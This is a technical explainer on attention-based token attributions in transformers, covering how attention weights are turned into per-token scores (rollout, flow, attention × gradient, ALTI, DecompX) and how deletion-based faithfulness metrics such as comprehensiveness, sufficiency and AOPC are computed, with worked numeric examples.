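# Measuring the faithfulness of attention-based token attributions

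## What is scored when attention is offered as an explanation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language software. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes many attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each position in the text draws on every other position. Researchers and developers often display these weights as a heat map, with the heavily weighted words in a darker colour, and offer it as an explanation of the model's answer. Researchers have built a range of tests to check whether such explanations are accurate. These tests score a *token attribution*, a list of numbers, one per input token, meant to express how much each token mattered to one prediction.

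### Attention, layers and heads

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers (512 in the original version). From the vector at each position it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update a given position, the model takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position, divides each result by the square root of the key's length, and passes the list through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the attention weights. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

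Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the dimension of each key. If the position of "dull" in "it was not dull" puts a weight of 0.7 on "not", 0.2 on itself and 0.05 on each of the other two words, then its output is mostly the value vector of "not", with smaller contributions from the other three.

One such computation is a *head*. The original transformer ran eight heads side by side, each with its own learned queries, keys and values, and then combined their outputs. A *layer* is a set of heads followed by a small network that processes each position separately, and the original encoder stacked six layers. A residual connection around each of these parts adds the part's input to its output, so each position keeps its old vector with the attention output added to it. BERT, the Google text encoder used in much of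 the research in this field, has twelve layers of twelve heads in its base size. For a 20-token sentence, that makes 144 tables of 400 weights each, or 57,600 weights in total.

Attention heat maps are hard to read because each layer computes its queries, keys and values from the output of the layer below. In the first layer, the vector at position five encodes the fifth token and its place in the sentence. In the next layer, the vector at that position also contains information that the heads drew from other positions, and the mixing continues with each layer. Researchers call these mixed vectors contextualised representations. A large weight on position five in a deep layer is therefore a weight on the mixture, but the heat map displays it as a weight on the fifth word.

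Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how far the blending goes in BERT. After the first layer, a token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6%. The share fell to 14.4% at the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of positions owed more to some other token than to their own. Yet a simple linear map could still recover the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time, so a position keeps a recognisable trace of its word even when most of its content came from elsewhere. (The shares themselves come from gradients, which is to say from a relative of the attributions that are under test here, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

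Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that language models gather sentiment at commas, full stops and names, and that attention heads in later layers read it from there. In short stories of the form "John hates parties, …", they replaced the internal values at the words before the comma with values from the opposite story, and the model's preference for the right answer shrank by 38%. Replacing the values at the commas alone shrank it by 37%. On real film reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, erasing the sentiment information at the commas reduced accuracy from 100% to 82%, and erasing it at every token reduced accuracy to 62%. A comma with a high attention weight may therefore carry sentiment that the model uses, but a reader who sees it highlighted will wrongly conclude that the model cares about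 punctuation or that the heat map is meaningless. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, identify this mixing of information between inputs as the likely reason that attention weights do not in general give faithful explanations.

Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many other sets of attention weights, all positive and adding up to 1, give the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so with 128 tokens, a position's weights can shift in at least 63 independent directions without changing the output. The proof covers only the weighted sum and leaves open whether the model's own queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. But it shows that part of a heat map for a long text can have no effect on the output. When Brunner and colleagues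 subtracted that part, the well-known concentration of attention on a separator token in BERT's middle layers disappeared.

### Three families of token attribution

Attention weights are one of several sources of token attributions, and evaluators mostly judge them by comparison with the others. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a general definition of attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The model is a function F that maps an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a class. An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of information.

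*Attention attributions* start from weights the model has already computed, so they need almost no extra computation. Raw attention uses the weights as they are. Because a softmax yields only positive numbers, raw attention cannot mark a token as evidence against the prediction. Many variants therefore combine the weights with something else. The most common, attention × gradient, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the predicted output with respect to that weight. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares nine attribution methods, seven of which build on attention.

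*Gradient attributions* use derivatives of the output with respect to the token embeddings: if a tiny change in a token's embedding would move the output a lot, the token gets a high score. Input × gradient multiplies that derivative by the embedding itself. The weakness of both is that a model's output can go flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives no credit for an output that it fully determines. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

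aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function this gives x a score of 1, as it should. In general the scores add up to the difference between the function's output for the input and its output for the baseline. For text, the baseline is usually an all-zero embedding.

*Perturbation attributions* change the input and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the inside of the model. *Leave-one-out* removes one token at a time and scores it by the change in the output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used it on a sentiment classifier and found that scores can be negative. For example, the model did better when "revelatory" was removed from the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". *LIME*, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why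 Should I Trust You?*, repeatedly removes random groups of words and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

Researchers first tried all three families on small classifiers and now also apply them to language models that generate text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compare methods from each family on Llama and Mistral. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses attention and gradient attributions as baselines for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes gradient and perturbation attributions in a comparison across six language models. The main difference with these models is that the scores refer to the probability of the next token instead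 of a class.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

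An attribution that highlighted "God" and "belief" for the same prediction would be wrong about this classifier, but most readers would find it the better explanation, because they would have used those words to sort the posts themselves. It would also hide what the classifier relies on, which anyone thinking of deploying it most needs to know.

The second attribution would be *plausible*, meaning that it agrees with what people consider the right evidence. The first is closer to being *faithful*, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasons.

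An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the model when the highlights looked sensible, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Much of the early work, including the dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention explains anything, looked for counterexamples and then declared a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because an explanation only approximates what the model does, so it loses information and will almost certainly differ from the model on some inputs. They propose measuring faithfulness for a particular model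 and task, or for a particular region of inputs, to determine when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They leave the formal definition to others. Their proposal explains why later work reports scores and rankings more often than verdicts.

### The missing ground truth

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) note in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that nobody generally knows the correct explanation, so every metric has to use a proxy instead of comparing an explanation with the correct one. People cannot supply the correct explanation either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it, and asking people anyway measures plausibility.

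Even complete knowledge of a model need not yield one true list of importances, because "importance" can mean several things once inputs act together. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input. A method from the economics of cost-sharing, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these two results over the other. Leave-one-out would give each input a full 1, because setting either to zero brings the output down to zero. Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the assumptions behind heat maps, that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. The word "not" is a common exception, since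 its effect depends on the words it negates.

Evaluators have no answer key for attributions, so they use indirect tests. The most popular test deletes the tokens that an attribution ranks highest and checks whether the prediction gets worse, which is the idea behind *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Other tests plant a known clue in the training data and check whether the attribution identifies it, though Madsen and colleagues object that results from a model trained on planted clues may not carry over to the model of interest. Liu and colleagues add that a faithful score should also have the right sign, so that a token with a high positive score supports the prediction.

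None of these substitutes measures faithfulness alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separates a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or from damage the test itself does to the input. Suppose an attribution ranks "Tuesday" first in a film review, and the predicted probability falls when an evaluator deletes the word. The evaluator cannot tell from the fall alone whether the model had learned to rely on an irrelevant word, in which case the attribution is right, or whether the gap in the sentence disrupted the model, as deleting some other word would have done.

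How useful a faithfulness score is depends on how the evaluator reduces thousands of attention weights to one number per token, how many tokens they delete and what they leave in their place, whether they retrain the model on the altered text, and whether they check the sign of an effect as well as its size. It also depends on what they compare the result with, such as random scores, another attribution, or the words that people marked as evidence.

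## Turning attention weights into one score per token

A test that deletes the most important token first needs a single ranking of the tokens, but BERT's attention weights are spread over 144 tables. Researchers have several ways of turning these weights into one number per token, and different methods can rank different tokens first.

The simplest conversion follows from the way BERT classifies a text. BERT places a special classification token at the start of the input, and the classifier on top of the model reads only the last layer's vector at that position. An evaluator can therefore take the weights that this position puts on each token in the last layer and average them over the heads:

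score(j) = (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(c, j)

Here H is the number of heads, c is the classification position, and Aₕ(c, j) is the attention weight from c to position j in head h. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024), which studies classifiers trained to agree with human-marked evidence, uses raw attention in this form.

For a 20-token sentence, the score uses only 240 of BERT's 57,600 attention weights. The other rows of the last layer can be safely ignored because the classifier doesn't use the outputs at those positions, but ignoring the eleven layers below loses information, since each position already holds a blend of many tokens by the time it reaches the last layer. The average also counts a head that barely affects the prediction as much as one that decides it.

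### Following attention down through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the last layer's weights back to the input. Both treat the model as a graph in which the nodes are the positions at each layer and the edges carry the attention weights, averaged over heads. *Attention rollout* multiplies the weights along each path from the top to a token and adds up the paths, which is the same as multiplying the layers' matrices. Because the residual connection also carries each position's old vector upwards, Abnar and Zuidema first average every matrix with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

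Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

The scores are the row of R that belongs to the classification position.

This can reverse a ranking even in a model with two tokens and two layers. Suppose that in layer 1, position 1 has attention weights of .2 on itself and .8 on position 2, while position 2 has weights of .6 on position 1 and .4 on itself. In layer 2, position 1, where the classifier reads the result, has weights of .4 on itself and .6 on position 2, so raw attention in the last layer ranks token 2 first.

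For rollout, averaging with the identity turns the two rows of layer 1 into (.6, .4) and (.3, .7), and the first row of layer 2 into (.7, .3). The scores are then:

token 1: .7 × .6 + .3 × .3 = .51

token 2: .7 × .4 + .3 × .7 = .49

One might think that the order reverses because position 2 had already drawn most of its content from token 1. That does help token 1, but not enough. Multiplying the two original matrices without the identity gives .44 for token 1 and .56 for token 2, so token 2 would still lead. The cause becomes visible when the product is split into the four routes that information can take, each of which counts for a quarter:

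| Route | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in both layers | .44 | .56 |
| Residual in layer 1, attention in layer 2 | .40 | .60 |
| Attention in layer 1, residual in layer 2 | .20 | .80 |
| Residual in both layers | 1.00 | .00 |
| Average | .51 | .49 |

Three of the routes give more weight to token 2, but token 1 scores higher because its own vector can bypass attention in both layers through the residual connection.

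The result therefore depends on setting the residual connection's share to one half. With a share of .45, token 2 again scores higher, by .52 to .48, and with a share of .8, token 1 leads by .75 to .25. Abnar and Zuidema get one half by adding the two matrices and rescaling, which ignores the lengths of the vectors that attention and the residual connection contribute. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) criticises this assumption and cites earlier measurements in which BERT's attention had less influence than its residual connection.

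*Attention flow* uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of its edge. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, and a maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that can pass between the classification position and a given token. In the example, token 1 can receive .6 through position 1 and .3 through position 2, for a total of .9. Token 2 can receive .4 and .3, for a total of .7. The tokens rank in the same order as with rollout, but the scores no longer add up to 1, because the algorithm treats each token separately and can use the same capacity again.

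Abnar and Zuidema found that flow tends to spread its scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout produces sharper peaks. Flow also takes far more computation. They estimate that it grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by sixteen, compared with four for rollout. On a small model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, scores from both methods tracked the effect of blanking out tokens much better than last-layer attention did. They also warn that in decoder models, where later tokens are hidden, both methods will favour the first tokens.

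### Weighing the vectors

A head's output is a sum of weighted vectors, so a large weight on a very short vector adds little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

score(i, j) = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖, with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i puts on position j, and xⱼ is the vector at position j. The matrix W_V and the offset b_V turn xⱼ into a value vector, which W_O maps back to the model's full width. Liu and colleagues describe the same method with a general transformation v(x), which can be the value mapping alone, without W_O. Two papers that report norm-weighted attention may therefore have computed different numbers.

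In BERT, the correction matters most for the tokens that dominate heat maps. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and compared attention weights with vector lengths. For the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, the rank correlation between the two was −.69. The heads that put the most weight on this token tended to give it the shortest vectors, so its contribution was small despite its large weights. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank correlated at .75 with its vector length but at only .06 with its attention weight, so raw attention weights leave out most of the reduction in the contribution of words like "the".

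However, length does not capture direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores even though they cancel in the sum. A token's vectors from different heads can also cancel. Adding them before measuring the length accounts for this, but averaging their lengths does not. The score also describes only one layer, so an evaluator still has to decide how to combine the layers.

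### Bringing in the prediction

None of these conversions uses the class that the model predicted. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout gives an input the same map for every class. For example, a film review gets the same heat map for "positive" and "negative".

*Attention × gradient* removes this limitation. If y is the model's output for the class in question, the last-layer version is:

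score(j) = (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(c, j) × ∂y/∂Aₕ(c, j)

By the chain rule, the gradient of y with respect to a weight is the dot product of the value vector at position j and the gradient of y with respect to the head's output at position c. The score is a first-order estimate of how much the weighted value vector adds to y. Norm-weighted attention uses only the vector's length, but this score depends on how far the vector points in a direction that raises y, so it can be negative. The gradient also reflects the feed-forward network and the classifier above the attention weights. It does not undo the mixing in the layers below, which is a limitation when evaluators apply the formula only to the last layer, as Liu and colleagues do in transformers.

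Chefer and colleagues combined gradients with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a procedure that works backwards from the prediction. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class. Each layer then divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays at 1. Transformers cause trouble for this scheme in two places. The multiplication of attention weights by value vectors does not preserve the total, and the residual addition can split it into huge opposing shares. If the two branches carry 148.4 and −147.4, their sum is 1, and the rule assigns them relevances of 148.4 and −147.4. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares to prevent this. They then compute a matrix for each layer and multiply the matrices as in rollout:

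Āₗ = I + meanₕ (∇Aₗ ⊙ Rₗ)⁺

Here ∇Aₗ holds the gradients with respect to the attention weights, Rₗ holds the relevance that reached those weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative values with zero.

The same three researchers soon dropped the relevance step. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use the attention weights in its place:

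Āₗ = meanₕ (∇Aₗ ⊙ Aₗ)⁺

R ← R + ĀₗR

R starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. Because R + ĀₗR equals (I + Āₗ)R, this is rollout with gradient-weighted matrices in place of raw ones. The identity keeps its full weight regardless of the size of the gradients. When the gradients are small, the product is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' matrices, and paths that pass through attention in several layers contribute little.

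Setting negative values to zero before averaging over heads can turn a token's score from negative to positive. Suppose one head gives a token an attention weight of .6, with a gradient of −.5, and another gives it a weight of .2, with a gradient of 1. The average weight is .4. Averaging attention × gradient gives (−.3 + .2)/2 = −.05, which marks the token as weak evidence against the class. If negative products are set to zero first, the score is (0 + .2)/2 = .10, which marks the token as evidence for the class.

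Chefer and colleagues measured how much the parts of their 2020 method contribute, though on images. When separating objects from background, the full method labelled 79.7% of pixels correctly. Using only the layer nearest the output reduced this to 78.3%, and replacing the gradients with attention weights reduced it to 77.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from how the method scores a single layer rather than from accumulating scores over all layers.

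### Splitting each vector into token shares

A different approach avoids both the gradient and the fixed half for the residual connection. The vector that leaves a layer's attention block is almost exactly a sum with one part per input position:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ) + constants

Tᵢ(xⱼ) is what position j adds to the output at position i. It includes all heads, their value and output matrices, and the layer normalisation that follows, with the scale fixed at its value for this input. When j = i, it also includes the residual connection, at its actual strength for this input.

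Ferrando and colleagues built ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) on this split. Earlier work had scored each part by its length. Ferrando and colleagues score it by how close it comes to the whole:

cᵢⱼ ∝ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁)

The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method uses it because a few dimensions in these models take very large values, which would dominate a norm that squares them. The method then scales the scores for each position to add up to 1 and multiplies the layers' matrices as in rollout.

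A small example shows how this differs from measuring length. Suppose three tokens contribute (4, 1), (−3, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to (2, 2). By ordinary length, the order is token 1, token 2, token 3. By closeness to the sum, token 3 gets two thirds of the credit, token 1 gets one third, and token 2, which points away from the sum, gets nothing. Within a layer, ALTI therefore gives no credit to a token that opposes the sum, but it records that token's influence as zero instead of negative.

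ALTI leaves out the feed-forward networks, and its final scores describe the vector at the classification position, regardless of which class the classifier assigns. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes *Value Zeroing*, a score that extends the analysis to the whole encoder layer, including the feed-forward network, because components other than attention can considerably change how information mixes.

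Modarressi and colleagues introduced DecompX in 2023. As Ferreira and colleagues describe it, the method includes the feed-forward networks and carries the separate token parts through the entire model, whereas ALTI reduces them to numbers at every layer. With DecompX, parts can therefore still cancel in later layers. A version that includes the final classifier gives signed scores. The method still requires a choice about how to divide the output of each feed-forward network's nonlinear function among the parts of its input, because there is no unique way to do so.

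Tracking all the parts takes a lot of memory and computation. For a text of 128 tokens, each layer has to keep 16,384 vectors instead of 128. Ferreira and colleagues could not run ALTI or DecompX on full-length film reviews because the computation took too long or ran out of memory on a large graphics processor.

The conversions differ in the parts of the model they take into account and in the kind of score they return:

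| Conversion | Layers | Residual connection | Value vectors | Feed-forward networks | Class-specific | Can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | Last | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rollout and flow | All | Fixed at one half | No | No | No | No |
| Norm-weighted attention | One | No | Length only | No | No | No |
| Attention × gradient | Usually last | No | Through gradient | Through gradient | Yes | Yes |
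| Chefer et al. 2020 | All | Identity added | Through gradient and relevance | Through gradient and relevance | Yes | No |
| Chefer et al. 2021 | All | Identity added | Through gradient | Through gradient | Yes | No |
| ALTI | All | As computed | Yes | No | No | No |
| DecompX with classifier | All | As computed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A faithfulness score for "attention" is therefore a score for the method in one of these rows. Liu and colleagues deleted top-ranked tokens in transformers that answer questions about images and measured the average fall in the predicted probability. The fall was .07 for rollout, .14 for last-layer attention and .32 for the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, against .03 for random scores. Someone who tested only rollout would have concluded that attention was barely better than chance. Agreement with human-marked words also varies widely. On one set of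 sentiment classifiers, where 50 is chance level, Ferreira and colleagues obtained 27.9 with rollout, 35.6 with last-layer attention and 59.0 with ALTI.

### Sub-words, special tokens and absolute values

Two evaluators who use the same formula can still rank words differently if they combine word pieces in different ways. BERT splits uncommon words into pieces and each piece gets its own score, but readers and human annotators work with whole words. Suppose "unwatchable" becomes three pieces with scores of .10, .12 and .08, while "dull" stays whole with a score of .15. Adding up the pieces gives "unwatchable" .30 and ranks it first. Taking their mean (.10) or maximum (.12) ranks "dull" first. Sums favour words with many pieces, and means understate a word whose importance is concentrated in one piece. The formulas above don't specify how to combine pieces, so an evaluator has to state the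 rule.

Special tokens also need a rule. Chefer and colleagues take the row for the classification token, then discard the scores of the classification token and the separators. With last-layer attention, this doesn't change the order of the remaining tokens, but it can hide how little weight they had. If the separator received .9 of the attention, rescaling the remaining scores to add up to 1 makes a faint pattern look strong.

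With rollout, it also matters when the special tokens are removed. Removing them from each matrix before multiplying cuts every path that runs through them, while removing them from the final row keeps those paths. In the two-token example, if position 1 were the classification token, the route that reversed the ranking would lead only to a token that the evaluator discards. The residual connection would still matter among the ordinary words, because it lets the classification position draw on them directly in each layer. Dropping punctuation marks is harder to justify, because language models can store a sentence's sentiment at its commas.

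The last choice is whether to rank tokens by signed scores or by their absolute values. Raw attention, rollout and ALTI scores are never negative, so this choice matters mainly for attention × gradient and for DecompX with its classifier. It also affects the methods that attention is compared with. Ferrando and colleagues reduce each token's gradient vector to one number by taking a norm or a mean of absolute values, which removes the sign.

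In the earlier negative review, "flat, but with a revelatory performance", an attribution might give "flat" a score of .30 and "revelatory" a score of −.35. Ranking the words by signed score puts "flat" first, and deleting it should lower the probability of the negative class. If the words are ranked by absolute value instead, "revelatory" comes first and deleting it should raise that probability, so a deletion test would give the attribution a lower score even though it was right about both words.

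## Measuring what happens when the top-ranked tokens are deleted

Many deletion tests report *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* as DeYoung and colleagues defined them for their ERASER benchmark.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Both measures apply to a *rationale*, a set of tokens offered as the evidence for a prediction. If m(x)ⱼ is the probability that model m gives to class j for the text x, and r is the rationale, then:

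comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x \ r is the text without the rationale, and j is the class that the model predicted for the full text. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of j falls when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when everything except the rationale is deleted, so lower is better, and a score of .40 indicates a rather insufficient rationale. The class j stays fixed even if a deletion makes the model predict another class. It need not be the correct class, since a model also relies on something when its prediction is wrong.

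Both measures can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when the rationale was deleted, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. It can happen when the rationale contains evidence against the predicted class, as when an evaluator ranks tokens by absolute value and deletes "revelatory" from a negative review. A negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. This is less worrying, because a good rationale can raise the model's confidence just by leaving out the counter-evidence.

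An attribution scores every token, so the evaluator has to decide how many of the top tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues take the top k, where k is the average length of the rationales that people marked in that dataset. This average varies a lot between datasets. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports an average of 82 marked words out of 774 in a set of film reviews, and 5 out of 21 in e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

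This cut-off takes little compute, but it requires human rationales, which most datasets lack. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) points out that it also makes scores incomparable across datasets, because k differs between them. Within a dataset, k is the same for every text, so a 100-word film review would lose 82 of its words. There is also no particular reason why a model should use as many words as people mark.

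### A ten-token review scored both ways

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "a must see film with superb acting and moving music" a .90 probability of being positive. Attention ranks "superb" first and "moving" second. A gradient attribution ranks "must" first and "see" second. The evaluator uses cut-offs of 10, 20 and 50%, which means the top one, two and five tokens, and records the probability of the positive class each time:

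| Tokens | Attention, deleted | Gradient, deleted | Attention, kept alone | Gradient, kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | .60 | .50 | .70 | .60 |
| Top 2 | .50 | .40 | .80 | .70 |
| Top 5 | .30 | .30 | .85 | .80 |
| Average fall from .90 | .43 | .50 | .12 | .20 |

Deleting the top-ranked tokens produces falls of .30, .40 and .60 for attention, an average of .43, and falls of .40, .50 and .60 for the gradient attribution, an average of .50. The gradient attribution scores better on comprehensiveness because its average fall is larger. When only the top-ranked tokens are kept, the falls for attention are .20, .10 and .05, an average of .12. Attention scores better on sufficiency because this is smaller than the gradient attribution's average of .20.

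The two results are compatible because the attributions highlight different kinds of evidence. "Superb" is praise even on its own, so it supports the prediction well without other words, but deleting it has a limited effect because "moving" and "must see" remain. "Must" is useful only as part of "must see", so deleting it breaks the phrase, but keeping it without "see" provides little evidence. Rankings therefore score higher on comprehensiveness when deleting their top tokens leaves no usable evidence, and higher on sufficiency when their top tokens support the prediction on their own.

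Carton and colleagues suggest a way to tell these cases apart. They remove a random share of the tokens from a rationale, return them to the rest of the text, and recompute both measures as the share grows. When the rationale's tokens depend on each other, sufficiency worsens quickly but comprehensiveness holds up, because half a phrase is of little use in either the rationale or the rest of the text. When the tokens are redundant, the reverse happens, because the rationale still works without a few of them, but each one returned to the text restores the prediction. If both measures decline slowly, many of the tokens were irrelevant, which neither measure penalises at a single cut-off. For example, a rationale that consists of the entire text has perfect sufficiency and very high comprehensiveness.

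### Averaging over cut-offs

An evaluator can avoid choosing one cut-off by using several and averaging the results. The idea comes from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked regions of 9 by 9 pixels by their heatmap scores. They replaced the top region with random pixels, ran the classifier, then did the same with the next region, and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. Plotting the classifier's output against the number of replaced regions gives a curve that falls steeply if the heatmap put the important regions first. Samek and colleagues summarised it as the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC:

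AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the last step, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. The divisor is L + 1 because the sum starts with the intact image, which contributes a fall of zero. With 100 steps, including this zero term lowers the result by about 1%.

DeYoung and colleagues adapted AOPC to texts of different lengths by replacing the steps with five cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Their formula keeps the extra term, so it divides the sum of five falls by six. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, use the same cut-offs but divide by five, and Zaman and Belinkov also describe a plain average. Dividing by six instead of five lowers a comprehensiveness score by a sixth.

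Dividing by six instead of five lowers a comprehensiveness score by a sixth, which can be more than the difference between the best and worst attributions in a study. On English sentence pairs, Zaman and Belinkov used the plain average and obtained scores between .278 and .316 for every attribution they tried. If they had divided by six, their best score would have been .263, lower than the worst score they reported. Anyone who copies values from two papers into one table therefore has to check the divisor first.

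The extra term is harder to interpret for sufficiency. Deleting no tokens leaves the model's probability unchanged, but keeping no tokens leaves an empty text, which usually gets a different probability from the full text. Suppose the classifier gives an empty review a .50 chance of being positive. Attention's sufficiency in the ten-token example is then .12 as a plain average, .09 if the evaluator divides by four and counts the extra term as zero, and .19 if they divide by four and count it as the .40 fall that an empty text produces. DeYoung and colleagues say only that they define the aggregate for sufficiency "analogously".

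Short texts cause another problem. The texts in e-SNLI average 16 tokens by ERASER's count, so the top 1% is 0.16 of a token and the top 5% is 0.8. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) reports an average of 18 tokens for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a common set of film-review snippets, so the same two cut-offs are below one token there too. Two of the five cut-offs therefore delete nothing if the evaluator rounds down, and if the evaluator rounds up, both delete the same single token, which then counts several times.

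In the ten-token review, the standard cut-offs become 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5 tokens with rounding down, and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 with rounding up. As a plain average, attention's comprehensiveness is .26 with rounding down and .38 with rounding up, while the gradient attribution's is .30 and .46. The gradient attribution scores higher under either rule, but attention with rounding up scores higher than the gradient attribution with rounding down. In long documents, the cut-offs are too coarse. The medical articles in ERASER average 4,761 tokens, so even the smallest cut-off removes about 48 at once, which makes it impossible to check whether an attribution got the top ten right.

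### Deletion and insertion curves

Many papers report a *deletion curve* or an *insertion curve* instead of AOPC. A deletion curve plots the model's probability as the evaluator removes tokens from the highest-ranked down, and a low curve is good. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds tokens in the same order, and a high curve is good. In the example, attention's deletion curve passes through .60, .50 and .30 and averages .47. Its insertion curve passes through .70, .80 and .85 and averages .78.

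Subtracting these averages from the original .90 gives attention's comprehensiveness (.43) and sufficiency (.12). At the same cut-offs, deletion curves and comprehensiveness therefore always rank the attributions for one model in the same order, as do insertion curves and sufficiency, so reporting all four does not amount to four independent tests.

When the cut-offs are unevenly spaced, AOPC also differs slightly from the actual area over the curve. Three of ERASER's five cut-offs fall within the first tenth of the text, so the average depends mostly on the top few tokens, while the area depends more on the long stretch between 20 and 50%. In the ten-token example, joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area over the curve as a share of the width gives .40 for attention and .46 for the gradient attribution, instead of .43 and .50.

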